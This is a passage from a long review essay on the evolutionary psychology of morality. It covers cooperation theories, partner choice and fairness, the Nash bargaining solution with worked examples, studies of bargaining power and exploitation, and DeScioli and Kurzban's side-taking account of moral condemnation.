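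Guzmán and colleagues also checked whether each person's answers were consistent with a single ranking of outcomes, using a test that economists apply to shoppers. Suppose one version puts 7 million soldiers and 2 million civilians at risk, and a participant saves all the civilians. She could have saved all 7 million soldiers instead, so she must rank 2 million civilians above 7 million soldiers, and therefore above 4 million. In another version, with 4 million soldiers and 3 million civilians, she sacrifices all the civilians to save all the soldiers. She could instead have saved 2 million civilians and 1 million soldiers, so she now ranks 4 million soldiers above 2 million civilians, which contradicts her earlier answer.

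A participant could commit up to 152 such contradictions over the 21 versions, and simulated participants who answered at random typically committed 61. In the original story, 71% of real participants committed none, as did 59% of those who chose compromises.

These results are hard to reconcile with Cushman and Greene's speculation that the alarm people feel at harming someone acts as an absolute demand, which the mind cannot weigh against anything else. If it did, compromises should have been rare and haphazard, but they were neither.

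Guzmán and colleagues also argue that conscious reasoning could not have produced such consistent compromises, because a participant would have to keep track of up to 435 earlier comparisons. That does not follow, because a participant could pass the test by following a simple rule, without remembering any earlier comparisons. For example, somebody who always spared half the civilians and saved half the soldiers would pass, apart from small effects of rounding, since those choices maximise *c* × *s*. The average answers moved with the rate of exchange, so participants can't all have been following that rule. But a rule of saving a larger share of the soldiers whenever each civilian death saves more of them would pass too, and anyone could follow it deliberately.

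The study also does not show that separate systems supplied the two values. Both values consisted of human lives, and a single system that counted lives and gave some more weight than others could have produced the same answers.

### Is cooperation too narrow, or too broad?

Much cooperation has nothing to do with morality. A hunter who goes to the hill when everyone else is at the river is foolish but has done nothing wrong. Bloom asks why people connect cooperation with duty and virtue instead of just liking it, as they like ice cream. Rats and dogs also cooperate, presumably without any idea of right and wrong. Curry and colleagues reply that we should expect morality to feel objective, because whether an act promotes cooperation does not depend on anyone's tastes and because other people impose the demands of cooperation on us. But where the other hunters went does not depend on anyone's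 tastes either, and they may also insist that he join them. The reply explains why a demand might seem to come from outside us, but not what makes it moral.

Bank robbers' loyalty to one another is also a form of cooperation, but most people condemn it. Curry and colleagues say that people condemn a form of cooperation only when it gets in the way of a larger one. In another of the published comments, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban object that people forbid killing one person to save five, although saving five looks like the larger cooperative achievement. Curry and colleagues answer that people make moral judgements by following conditional rules, not by calculating consequences case by case. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but the two fit together awkwardly. If people compare forms of cooperation by size, their verdicts on such trolley cases are puzzling. If they follow fixed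 rules, the theory needs some other account of which rule takes priority when rules conflict.

The philosopher David Wong has nearly the opposite worry, that the concept of cooperation may be too broad and indeterminate to show which forms of cooperation suit which conditions. Curry and colleagues' treatment of the Chuuk thief supports this worry. They suggest that respect for a display of dominance had overridden respect for property, which turns the only counterexample into another case of cooperation. They may be right, but a theory that counts bravery, deference, revenge and forgiveness all as virtues can find one to fit most cases. They also offer several cooperative explanations of the Hindu ban on killing cows.

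Curry and colleagues can fairly reply that their theory does rule some things out. Mikhail's grammar has a basic rule against battery, and Bloom also thinks that the wrongness of hitting people may be at the core of morality. Curry and colleagues predict that people will judge harm by its context, condemning unprovoked attacks, approving of punishment and self-defence, and treating harm in some kinds of open competition as neutral. But a grammar with exceptions for punishment, self-defence and competition would yield the same judgements. A better test would be to state in advance which game people are playing, change the payoffs, and see whether their approval changes too.

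### What each account makes of the drawer

For Curry and colleagues, the granola bar is most obviously a case of possession. The colleague had it first, so the worker should leave it alone. Their account also helps decide whether her habit of telling people to help themselves still counts when she is away, which the moral grammar left open. If the rule exists to prevent fights, and she wouldn't fight over a granola bar, there is no contest to settle and he may take one.

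Other games may also apply. If he bought her lunch last week, the bar might be a returned favour. If the office paid for the bars jointly, the problem is how to divide them. The theory identifies facts that should matter, but it can't settle cases where those facts support different judgements, because nobody has specified how much a returned favour counts against prior possession.

Cosmides and colleagues would predict that the verdict depends on why the worker is hungry. People should be more willing to let him have a bar if he is hungry through bad luck, because somebody stole his lunch, than if he never bothers to bring lunch. Two equally hungry workers in front of identical drawers could then get different verdicts. This prediction distinguishes their account from an account based only on how much each person gains or loses from the bar, which would predict the same verdict for both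 workers.

Guzmán and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a forager with a sick brother considers stealing fish from a neighbour. They ask whether he should take any fish and, if so, how many. Suppose the drawer holds two bars. Eating one raises the worker's welfare by 6, and eating both raises it by 8. Losing one lowers the colleague's welfare by 4, and losing both lowers it by 9. If both people count equally, taking one bar scores 2 and taking both scores −1, so he should take one. But if she has been generous to him in the past, her welfare may count for more. If it counts double, taking one bar scores −2 and taking both scores −10, so he should leave them both.

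The verdict depends on the weights, and the consistency test cannot establish what they should be. It could show that someone applies the same weights to each drawer, but a person who always gave the colleague's loss no weight would also pass.

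## Fairness as a bargaining solution

Most people think that whoever contributes more to a joint effort should get more of the proceeds. They also think that a passer-by may owe a beggar a few coins but not half his wealth, and that a year in prison is too much for stealing an apple. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, point out that people with such views judge as if they had bargained over the benefits and burdens of cooperation. Philosophers from Hobbes to Rawls have described morality as such a contract. But nobody ever made the contract, so the comparison describes the pattern of our judgements without explaining it.

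Baumard and colleagues compare this missing contract to the missing designer in biology. Darwin explained how living things could come to look designed without a designer. Baumard and colleagues propose that natural selection also gave people a sense of fairness, which leads them to the terms they would have agreed on.

Baumard and colleagues' theory is narrower than Curry and colleagues' account of morality as cooperation. Baumard and colleagues take morality to imply impartiality, so they do not count parents favouring their own children, or friends favouring each other, as moral in itself. They can therefore explain why much cooperation has nothing to do with morality, but they need another explanation for the duties people feel towards their families.

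### Partners who can leave

Earlier theories of mutually beneficial cooperation mostly concerned two individuals who could not change partners, and who each kept the other cooperating by threatening to stop. This arrangement, called partner control, cannot explain fairness. Suppose two people can catch ten fish together but none alone. Both gain from fishing together whether they split the catch nine to one or five to five, so the threat to stop can sustain either division. The division will probably depend on who is stronger or more stubborn, and it need not reflect who did the work.

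In partner choice, by contrast, people choose whom to cooperate with and are free to switch to someone else. Baumard and colleagues illustrate this with the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off larger fish, its clients, but sometimes cheats by eating their mucus. A cheated client leaves for another cleaner to get better service, not to punish the first one, but the cheater is still worse off because it loses clients.

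Now suppose many equally skilled people fish in pairs and can change partners whenever they like. If the one who steers the boat gets six fish and the one who handles the net gets four, everybody will want to steer, and nobody will agree to handle the net until the shares are equal. After that, someone who demands nine fish will find no partner, because anyone he asks can get five elsewhere. Someone who offers his partner nine will have plenty of partners but will take home one fish a trip when he could have had five. Even if one partner is much stronger, his strength won't get him a larger share as long as the other can leave.

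The same reasoning leads to unequal shares when people contribute unequally. If one job in a joint project takes three days and another takes one, the person who does the long job should get three times as much. If she got any less, she would do better to take the one-day job in three different projects. Skilled people should also get more, because they make every project they join productive and so have better alternatives.

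The theory requires that our ancestors could change partners and find out about one another. As evidence, Baumard and colleagues cite studies of recent foragers. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, people in a dispute often move away. A Chenchu man in India usually has two or three other groups he could join, and if he is notorious for selfishness, they may all turn him down, which would discourage selfishness. But with so few groups to choose from, a weak member who regularly gets a poor share can't easily leave, so the theory gives less reason to expect equal shares.

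### From fair dealing to a sense of fairness

So far, the argument explains only why a calculating person would deal fairly when others might find out. Baumard and colleagues treat this as the first of two steps. The second explains why people care about fairness for its own sake.

Baumard and colleagues ask us to imagine choosing between two partners who have both been reliable. Bob respects other people's interests when doing so benefits him, while Ann respects them because she thinks she should. Ann is the better choice because she is less likely to cheat when she could gain from it, so people who can tell the difference will choose partners like her. In one experiment that Baumard and colleagues describe, participants judged a hospital administrator who could either save a boy's life or save the hospital $1 million. They thought best of him when he chose the boy quickly, and thought less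 of him when he hesitated, even if he chose the boy in the end. In another experiment, 122 school students guessed what their classmates had done in an anonymous game about sharing money, and they did better than chance.

Bob can also ruin his reputation with a single mistake, such as wrongly thinking he is alone. Baumard and colleagues conclude that the most efficient way to seem fair may be to be fair. The evolved function of Ann's fairness would then be to secure a good reputation, though that would not be her aim. However, guessing better than chance is a low standard, and the advantage of being sincere will depend on how often people catch a skilful Bob.

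The theory also predicts that evolution should not have favoured people who would sacrifice themselves and their partners for the good of a larger group. Utilitarians may admire such people, but few people would choose them as partners for cooperative work such as hunting.

### Ten tokens and an outside option

When people value things differently, it is unclear what counts as an equal share. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a precise standard for such cases. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their outside options, meaning what each would get if they reached no agreement.

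Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens. Each token is worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second, and if they can't agree, neither gets anything. The last column of the table shows how the product changes if the first person could get $4 by walking away.

| Tokens to first and second | Value to first | Value to second | Sum | Product | Product if first could get $4 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
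| 0 and 10 | $0 | $20 | 20 | 0 | first refuses |
| 4 and 6 | $4 | $12 | 16 | 48 | 0 × 12 = 0 |
| 5 and 5 | $5 | $10 | 15 | **50** | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| 6 and 4 | $6 | $8 | 14 | 48 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| 7 and 3 | $7 | $6 | 13 | 42 | 3 × 6 = **18** |
| 8 and 2 | $8 | $4 | 12 | 32 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 10 and 0 | $10 | $0 | 10 | 0 | 6 × 0 = 0 |

The sum is greatest when the second person gets everything, which gives the first no reason to agree. The product is greatest when each gets five tokens. This would still be true if each token were worth $200 to the second person, because that would multiply every product by the same number. So nobody has to work out whether one person gets twice as much pleasure from a token as the other.

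With an outside option of $4, the first person gets seven tokens and the second gets three. In effect, he first takes four tokens to match what he could get elsewhere, and then they split the remaining six evenly. He has done nothing to earn the two extra tokens, and the total value falls from $15 to $13 because those tokens go to the person who values them less.

Nash chose the product because it follows from conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, not because it gave appealing answers. No other division should be better for both parties. Parties in identical positions should get the same. Changing the units used to measure one party's gains should not change the settlement, and neither should removing a division that the parties would have rejected anyway. He proved that only the product rule meets all four conditions. Marr wanted an argument of this form for the cash register.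 But none of Nash's conditions concerns need, effort, or how the first person came by his $4.

In the generalised version of the solution, each gain has an exponent, and the person with the larger exponent gets more. If the exponents are 0.7 and 0.3 and neither person has an outside option, the tokens again split seven to three. So a researcher who chooses the exponents after seeing how people divide the tokens can make the theory fit any division.

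### How self-interest could lead to a product

The fishing example explains why equals would share equally, but not why evolution would lead people to maximise the product of their gains. André, Debove and colleagues (2022) assume that natural selection favours people who appear to be good partners to invest in. Anyone who takes a larger share today gains immediately but becomes less attractive to future partners. In a two-player model, they show that this trade-off leads individuals to maximise the generalised Nash product at evolutionary equilibrium, when no other way of behaving could spread.

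A simple example, much cruder than an evolutionary model, shows how a trade-off like this can favour the split that maximises the product of the two partners' gains. Suppose a hunter divides ten units of meat with his partner after every hunt, and the number of hunts he is invited to each month equals the number of units he gives away per hunt. If he keeps nine units, he goes on one hunt and ends the month with nine. If he keeps seven, he goes on three hunts and ends with 21. Keeping five gives him 25, and keeping three gives him 21 again. His monthly total is what he keeps per hunt multiplied by what his partner gets, so the split that is best for him also maximises the product of their gains.

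The even split depends on how strongly invitations respond to generosity. If they rose with the square root of what he gives away, he would do best to keep about 6.7 units. If they rose with the square, he would do best to keep about 3.3. Both answers maximise a generalised Nash product, with different exponents. So even if selection leads people to maximise a product of this kind, the result will look fair only if reputation matters to about the right degree.

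André and colleagues' result therefore relies on substantial assumptions. Reputation has to affect future opportunities, so other people must learn how someone behaved and be able to act on it. The model has two players, whereas many moral questions involve large groups or people who are not party to the deal. It also describes behaviour at equilibrium, and human populations may not have reached one. It does not directly explain why bystanders condemn wrongs done to others, which the psychologist Peter DeScioli attributes to bystanders' need to choose the same side as each other.

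Philosophers also disagree about whether models like this are about morality at all. *A Morality EGT Can Model* (2026) describes this difficulty for evolutionary game theory (EGT). Modellers have shown that strategies resembling moral behaviour can spread among agents who adopt whatever serves them best, but critics deny that this accounts for anything we would call morality or justice. The hunter in the example shares his meat evenly without thinking about fairness. Baumard and colleagues' second step is meant to fill this gap, but we still need evidence that people's moral judgements follow the bargaining solution.

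### Who goes down the well?

Economists have found that people divide money partly according to power. Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, review experiments in which players with more power demanded and kept more, and in which both stronger and weaker players accepted some unequal divisions as fair. But stronger players also tend to be biased in their own favour, which makes their opinions weak evidence, so Le Pargneux and Cushman asked people who had nothing to gain.

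Five experiments with 3,025 American participants used short stories about two people who would both benefit if one of them did something unpleasant. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Sam has the stronger bargaining position because he would lose less by leaving his watch there. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate it would be for one man to ask the other to go. Across seven stories, the average was 60 when the stronger party asked and 42 when the weaker party did. When one of them flatly refused to do the job, the averages were 53 and 32.

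On this scale, 50 means neither appropriate nor inappropriate. So participants did not particularly admire a strong party who refused, but they thought a weak party who refused was behaving badly.

Le Pargneux and Cushman expected the size of the advantage to matter too, but it hardly did. Frank's refusal to climb down got an average of about 30 whether he had lost a bracelet, a gold chain or his wedding ring. This result is compatible with a bargaining theory because the job can't be divided, and in that case Nash's standard gives the same answer for any size of gap. Suppose the ring is worth 100 to Frank, the watch is worth 20 to Sam, and getting muddy costs either of them 10. If Frank goes, the product of their gains is 90 × 20, or 1,800. If Sam goes, it is 100 × 10, or 1,000. With a bracelet worth 40, the products are 600 and 400, so Frank should climb down in both cases. The sum of their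 gains is the same whoever goes, so a theory based on total welfare gives no reason to choose one man over the other.

Still, participants may have followed a simpler rule, unrelated to power, that whoever gains most should do the dirty work. The fifth experiment tests the bargaining theory more directly by changing what the parties could do without each other. For example, Brian and George both want a business deal, and one of them has to spend a day travelling to finalise it. Brian could make a similar deal with somebody else, but George has no alternative, and losing the deal would put his company at risk. Participants again favoured the stronger party, but by much less, with averages of 54 and 52 for a request and 40 and 33 for a refusal. The weaker party still stands to gain more from the deal, so the simpler rule remains possible.

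Alternatives made a larger difference in one of the first seven stories. Two colleagues, Bob and James, share a taxi that can get one of them home in 30 minutes and the other in an hour. By train, Bob would need a little over an hour and James two hours. Participants rated Bob's request to go first at 63 and James's at 48. If Bob goes second, he gets home hardly any sooner than by train, so he has almost no reason to share the taxi. People may care more about both sides getting something worthwhile than about who has more power. The Nash product also requires both sides to gain, because it falls to zero when either gains nothing.

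The experiments used only twelve stories, all about men with American names, and nothing was at stake for the participants. The results also have to be reconciled with much research in which people favour equal shares. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, suggest that the difference depends on whether the logic of bargaining drives the interaction. People might then let power count in a business deal but not when they cut a birthday cake. This may well be right, but bargaining would then be the standard for only one part of morality, and researchers would need a way to predict which situations people will treat as bargains.

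### When one side has nowhere to go

Exploitation is a harder test, because bargaining power can justify a very poor deal in such cases. Suppose a day's work brings an employer $100, and the worker could make $10 doing something else. If the employer can't find anybody else, the Nash solution is a wage of $55, halfway between $10 and $100. Now suppose other people would do the job for $12. The employer can then make $88 without this worker, and the Nash solution falls to $11, even though the work and its value haven't changed.

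If fairness is the Nash solution, $11 is a fair wage. Many people would call it exploitation. Jacobin's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (2026) reports a study in which people across the political spectrum understood exploitation as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes. On that understanding, a deal can be wrong because one side used its power unjustly to get it. Nash's formula uses the two sides' bargaining power to set the price, but has no term for whether using that power is just.

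Malter and Metcalfe (2026), in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people directly about the morality of two scenarios whose outcomes were "rational" in Nash's sense. Over 80% of participants considered the outcome immoral in one scenario, but only a plurality did in the other. Malter and Metcalfe conclude that people may behave as bargaining theory predicts without regarding the result as moral.

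Malter and Metcalfe refer to both Nash equilibria and Nash's bargaining solution, which are different things. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Two traders who cheat each other may be in equilibrium even though both would gain from an agreement to stop. The bargaining solution rules out any outcome that both parties could improve on in this way, so people's disapproval of an equilibrium would not be evidence against the bargaining theory. But Malter and Metcalfe's figures are for what they call the "Nash Pareto-optimal outcome", which no change could improve for one party without making the other worse off, so they do seem to be testing the right thing. The difference between their two results also suggests that people's judgements depend a lot on the story, and two stories can't show how often people reject such outcomes.

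Their finding is compatible with Le Pargneux and Cushman's, because the two studies addressed different questions. Someone can think a powerful person's demand is immoral and still judge the same demand more harshly when a weak person makes it.

### What defenders can reply

One reply is that the theory describes how people judge without endorsing those judgements. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, quotes Le Pargneux and Cushman's warning that leniency towards people in better bargaining positions "could make for unfair outcomes". This reply answers the charge that the theory defends sweatshops, but not Malter and Metcalfe's objection, because their evidence is about how people judge.

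A better reply is based on partner choice. Baumard and colleagues expect fairness only where people have alternatives, and say that otherwise a power struggle is likely to settle the matter. They would therefore predict that the worker will get $11, but not necessarily that anyone will call it fair. If our sense of fairness evolved among people who could leave a bad partner, it may lead us to compare the wage with what the worker would get if he had other employers to choose from, which would be far more than $11.

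But this reply is hard to reconcile with the story of the well, where people seemed to care about Frank and Sam's real positions. Le Pargneux and Cushman say that their results support theories in which people imagine a bargain between the parties as they are. The results are harder to explain if people imagine bargainers who don't know which position they will occupy, or who start from a point where they can't exploit their power. A defender seems to have to say that people imagine a bargain from the real positions at the well but from more equal ones in the sweatshop, and to explain when they switch.

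Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, trace the problem to a confusion between two traditions. Contractarians, who follow Hobbes, ask what self-interested people would agree to, so power matters. Contractualists, who follow Kant, ask what people could justify to one another as equals, so power should not matter. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar think that moral judgements about unequal parties cannot be explained without standards of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest. But if people already hold those standards when they bargain, bargaining can't have produced all of them.

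Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, similarly argue that a complete theory has to consider whether existing power hierarchies and distributions of resources are just. They add that people often accept an outcome they would otherwise reject if it came from a fair procedure, such as one that was unbiased and gave them a say. Nash's formula leaves this out because it covers only what each party ends up with. They also doubt that people are good at imagining agreements, since negotiators tend to overestimate both how fair their own position is and how much others will agree with it.

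A robbery shows why the theory needs some idea of rights. Suppose a man with a gun demands a wallet. If the outside option is that the victim refuses and gets shot, handing over the wallet is a mutually beneficial deal, because the robber gets the money and the victim lives. We can avoid this result by measuring gains from what each would have if nobody had threatened anybody, in which case the victim only loses. But that starting point assumes a right not to be threatened, which does not come from the bargain.

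Slavery raises the same problem, because the slave owner decides what will happen to a slave who refuses to work. Stanford and Poulin, in *The difference between street parking and slavery*, object instead that people experience moral norms as imposed from outside, and not as something they are free to change or ignore. The results of a bargain don't normally feel like that. Two neighbours can renegotiate who parks where, but few people think that slavery would become acceptable if everyone involved agreed to it. Baumard and colleagues explain why fairness feels like more than a deal by pointing out that people look for partners who value it for its own sake. That explains why someone would keep to fair terms even when doing so is against their interests, but not why some terms seem non-negotiable.

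Levine and colleagues, whose theory of moral judgement as approximate agreement prompted these commentaries, replied in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026). They say the commentaries have clarified the theory's limitations, and they use them to revise it.

### The price of a granola bar

Levine and colleagues think that people use mental shortcuts rather than calculating the product of gains, but the calculation shows what a bargaining theory implies. Suppose, as before, that taking a bar from a colleague's desk would raise the worker's welfare by 6 and lower the colleague's by 4. If only total welfare matters, he may take it and give nothing back. In a bargain, however, she needs a reason to agree. The product is greatest if he does her a favour that costs him 5 and is worth 5 to her, because each of them then gains 1. This counts in the theory's favour,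 since most people probably think that he should replace the bar.

But suppose that he is diabetic, his blood sugar is falling, and the bar is worth 100 to him. The best price by Nash's standard rises from 5 to 52 because he needs the bar so badly, yet most people would say that his colleague should give it to him for free.

Baumard et al.'s idea of help as mutual insurance, like the Ache's sharing of meat, could solve this problem. If the two colleagues are equally likely to be without food, they could agree in advance that whoever has some will give it to the other for free. In the ordinary case, the hungry one gains 6 and the other loses 4, so each gains 1 on average. In the emergency, the average gain is 48. Greater need now makes the agreement more valuable, and the bar is still free.

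However, both bargains are between the same two people over the same bar, so a defender has to explain why moral judgement would follow the second and not the first. The colleague would also gain nothing directly from the insurance if she never forgot her lunch and had no illness, but people would still expect her to give the bar to a man about to faint. Baumard and colleagues could answer that refusing would put off potential partners, though how much that would hurt her depends on who hears about it.

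## Condemnation as a way for bystanders to choose the same side

If a man is about to faint and his colleague refuses him a granola bar, people in the office who hear about it will think badly of her. Some may tell her so, although she has done nothing to them and they risk making an enemy. Partner choice explains why she should care about her reputation, but it is less clear why the others should bother to condemn her.

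DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), in *Mysteries of morality*, argue that evolutionary theories since Darwin have mostly explained conscience, which governs a person's own acts, and have neglected condemnation. In *A solution to the mysteries of morality* (2013), they propose that condemnation guides bystanders to choose the same side in a quarrel, which spares them from fighting one another.

### Actors, victims and bystanders

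The argument begins with a comparison from biology. When moth larvae attack maize, the plant gives off a chemical that attracts wasps, which inject their eggs into the larvae. The plant and the wasp take part in the same conflict, but the plant's problem is to send the signal and the wasp's is to detect it, so they have evolved different equipment.

Moral wrongs often involve a third party, the bystander, as well as an actor and a victim. In American crime figures that DeScioli and Kurzban cite, third parties were present at 72% of assaults, and roughly half of them became involved. The actor decides beforehand whether to act, and he knows what he intends. A bystander usually judges afterwards and has to guess at the intention. She must also consider whether others will believe an accusation and whether the accused will retaliate. The victim tries to avoid the harm, take revenge or recruit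 help.

DeScioli and Kurzban infer that conscience and condemnation are separate mechanisms. The inference is plausible but not secure. They compare the two to speaking and understanding speech, which also pose different problems. But people use the same vocabulary to speak and to understand, so actors and bystanders might likewise use a single sense of what is wrong.

The next premise is that theories of altruism don't explain condemnation. Natural selection can favour parents who look after their own children, but that gives them no reason to condemn a stranger who neglects his. An aversion to incest protects people from the harms of inbreeding, but it doesn't explain why they want others punished for incest. People might even gain an advantage by encouraging their rivals to commit it.

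Conscience is easier to explain if we start from condemnation. Once people punish certain acts, those who avoid them do better. DeScioli and Kurzban therefore suggest that conscience evolved at least partly as a defence against condemnation. They cite experiments in which participants assigned themselves and another person to two tasks, one more pleasant than the other. Participants could flip a coin to decide, and nearly all said afterwards that this was the right thing to do, but only about half did it. Among both those who flipped and those who didn't, 90% gave themselves the better task, though an honest coin would have given it to only half of those who flipped.

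These participants evidently cared more about looking fair than being fair. They may still have had a sincere conscience that lost to temptation, and the result is little evidence of how conscience evolved. If people prefer partners who are sincerely fair, as Baumard and colleagues argue, that preference would favour a conscience that does more than keep up appearances.

### The cost of an even split

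Suppose two people in a hamlet of eight quarrel, and the other six have to choose sides. Three of these bystanders are friends of one disputant, and three are friends of the other. A bystander loses 1 for every bystander on the opposite side, because she may have to fight them, and loses 2 if she opposes her friend. If the bystanders always back the stronger disputant, he learns that he can get away with anything and later takes something worth 2 from each of them. These numbers are invented, but the example is based on the three strategies for choosing sides that DeScioli (2016) compares in *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*.

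| What all six bystanders do | Sides | Fighting | Opposing a friend, on average | Later bullying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back their friends | 3 against 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Back the stronger disputant | 6 against 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Oppose whoever broke a shared rule | 6 against 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If bystanders side with their friends, the two sides are evenly matched, which makes for the most damaging kind of fight. Backing the stronger disputant avoids the fight but creates a tyrant. If all six bystanders side against whoever breaks a rule about what people may do, they choose the same side without always favouring the same person.

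The content of the rule hardly matters for getting bystanders to choose the same side. DeScioli gives the example of a rule against stealing and a rule against refusing to share, which can put opposite people in the wrong in the same dispute. If a hungry worker takes a colleague's granola bar, the office could unite against him for stealing or against her for refusing to share. Either would prevent a week of feuding, provided that everyone applied the same rule.

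Once everybody follows the rule, nobody gains by abandoning it. A bystander who backs her guilty friend faces five opponents and loses 5, whereas she loses 2 if she opposes him. But the other two strategies are also stable. If everyone else is loyal, a bystander who deserts her friend faces two opponents instead of three but also loses the friendship, so she loses 4 instead of 3. If everyone else backs the bully, anyone who opposes him faces five opponents. DeScioli accepts that moral side-taking is only one equilibrium, and that hierarchy or alliances settle disputes in some areas of life. The table therefore explains why people would keep using moral rules, but not how they came to adopt them.

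The theory also leaves out the possibility of not taking a side. DeScioli points out that when both disputants ask the same person for support, she is bound to damage at least one relationship. But a bystander who annoys both sides by doing nothing may still lose less than one who joins the fight. The theory works only if bystanders lose a lot by staying neutral, and how much they lose probably varies a lot between a small village and a city.

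### Acts, outcomes and friends

DeScioli thinks the theory explains several features of moral judgement that are puzzling if morality exists to promote welfare. One is that people condemn certain acts even when they would do good, such as pushing one man off a bridge to save five. Defenders of cooperation theories sometimes say that such judgements come from simple rules that usually do good but fail in unusual cases. DeScioli replies with an experiment he ran with Kurzban and Fein, in which participants were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than to kill one stranger to save five strangers. If the ban on killing were a rough rule for helping others, we would expect it to be at least as strong for brothers, but caring more about the people involved seems to weaken it.

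That is good evidence against one version of the shortcut idea, but it isn't direct evidence for side-taking. The side-taking theory explains why bystanders should look at what disputants did rather than who they are, but it doesn't immediately explain why they should ignore the results. A rule of opposing whoever did more harm would also disregard power and friendship. DeScioli must also claim that people can agree more easily about acts than about outcomes. That may be true of a complicated feud, but in the bridge case everyone can see that five deaths are more than one.

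The theory does better with impartiality. If bystanders judged their friends leniently, they would be back to the case in the first row of the table, so they have to be willing to oppose a friend, or at least to look as if they are. *Standing on principle* reports experiments on how people judge someone who has sided against a friend. Participants excused the disloyalty when the friend had violated the side-taker's own moral principle, but not when the side-taker had some other motive, whether selfish or altruistic.

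However, other people's moral judgements did not excuse disloyalty. This is a problem for the theory, because if moral judgement exists to put us on the same side as everyone else, "everyone else thinks you were wrong" should be an excellent excuse. Perhaps people who give this excuse seem to be only following the crowd, and likely to desert their friends as soon as the crowd turns against them.

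### Letting the clock run out

People also condemn harmful omissions less than equally harmful acts, a pattern known as the omission effect. In one study, participants thought it worse to recommend a dressing containing cayenne pepper to a tennis rival who was allergic to the pepper than to say nothing while he chose the dressing himself. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012) found the effect for all twelve offences they tested, involving sex, food, property and group loyalty.

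DeScioli and Kurzban (2009) suggest that omissions may be harder to prove, so bystanders who condemn them are less likely to win support and more likely to suffer retaliation. If bystanders are lenient about omissions, people who expect to be judged should prefer to do harm by omission.

DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) tested this in *The omission strategy* with an online game played for real money. One player, the owner, received a dollar, and another, the taker, had 15 seconds to choose between taking 10 cents of it and taking 90. If the time ran out, the taker got 85 cents and the owner got nothing, so waiting was worse for both of them than taking 90 cents. In one version, a third player could then deduct up to 30 cents from the taker's earnings, at no cost to himself.

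The first experiment had 225 participants across the three roles. The share of takers who let the clock run out rose from 28% when nobody could punish them to 51% when a third player could. A second experiment, with 186 participants, added the option of an even split, and the possibility of punishment again raised the share who waited, from 21% to 49%. In the first experiment, third players deducted an average of 14 cents for waiting and 21 cents for taking 90 cents. In the second, they deducted 16 and 24 cents.

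In two follow-ups, takers could get the 85 cents only by actively choosing it. Between 6% and 16% did so, and the possibility of punishment made no significant difference. Third players now punished this choice more than taking 90 cents, so their earlier leniency had depended on how the owner lost the money rather than how much she lost. In the first experiment, owners rated waiting and taking as almost equally wrong (4.4 and 4.6 on a seven-point scale), whereas third players rated waiting at 4.3 and taking at 5.5. This supports DeScioli and Kurzban's view that victims and bystanders judge differently.

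Waiting earned takers little extra money in the first experiment. After punishment, they kept an average of about 71 cents if they waited and 69 if they took the 90 cents. Participants expected third players to deduct 21 cents for waiting and 23 for taking, a saving of 2 cents that would not cover the 5-cent cost of waiting. These expectations are averaged across all three roles, so the takers who waited may have expected more leniency than that. They may also have disliked being condemned, not just fined.

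*Is the act-omission distinction strategic?* (2011), a comment on the study, describes it as a demonstration of how people take punishment into account when choosing how to hurt someone. That finding is about the takers and leaves open why third players were lenient, which is the part that matters for a theory of condemnation. Third players may have suspected that some takers had just been slow. It may also be more efficient in ordinary life to punish acts than omissions, because one person usually does the harm while many could have prevented it. Either explanation would produce the omission effect even if bystanders had no need to take the same side.

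### Eight players and one prize

The experiment in DeScioli and Kimbrough's *Alliance Formation in a Side-Taking Experiment* (2018) comes closer to the situation in the hamlet. In groups of eight, two players at a time fought over an indivisible prize worth real money, and the other six took sides. The player with more supporters won. Each player ranked all the others in order of loyalty and automatically supported whichever disputant they had ranked higher. The researchers varied how much players knew about one another's loyalties and whether they could send public messages.

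Players quickly formed alliances, and did so more when they knew more about others' loyalties. They rarely united behind the leading player or tried to even out the winnings when they couldn't send messages. When they could, some groups invented a scheme to rotate the rankings, so that they all chose the same side in each dispute and everyone had a turn at the top.

These groups solved both problems in the table, avoiding both fights with one another and the creation of a tyrant, without judging anybody's conduct. They had no chance to judge it, because the disputants had done nothing wrong and players could rank only people. The experiment is good evidence that bystanders face a real problem and that alliances are a common response to it. But it also produced an alternative to moral judgement, because taking turns solved the problem just as well. A follow-up experiment could show players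 how each dispute began and test whether they start siding against the person who began it.

### Would any signal do?

If bystanders only need a shared signal, it is strange that different societies have such similar rules. Most of the societies that Curry and colleagues surveyed respect property, and rules against harm and unfairness are familiar nearly everywhere. Behaviour is also not an especially good signal, since thefts often have no witnesses, whereas a whole village can watch a coin toss. Some societies have settled disputes by casting lots or by ordeal, but most people don't regard the loser of a coin toss as wicked.

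Intentions are harder to observe than thefts, yet they have a large effect on moral judgement. For example, a hungry worker might take a colleague's granola bar because she once told him privately that he always could. Since a private permission can't serve as a public signal, the theory seems to predict that it will count for much less than the same permission announced at a staff meeting, even among people who are certain that she gave it. Researchers could easily test this, and a large difference would be surprising.

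DeScioli partly explains the content of rules. He describes moral debates as fights over how later fights will end, and cites experiments in which people argued for the rules that benefited them most. Most people would lose more from theft than they would gain, so most will support a rule against it. This is sensible, but it makes the theory less distinctive, because coordination would then explain only why people enforce rules together. Mutual benefit would explain which rules they have, much as Curry and colleagues say.

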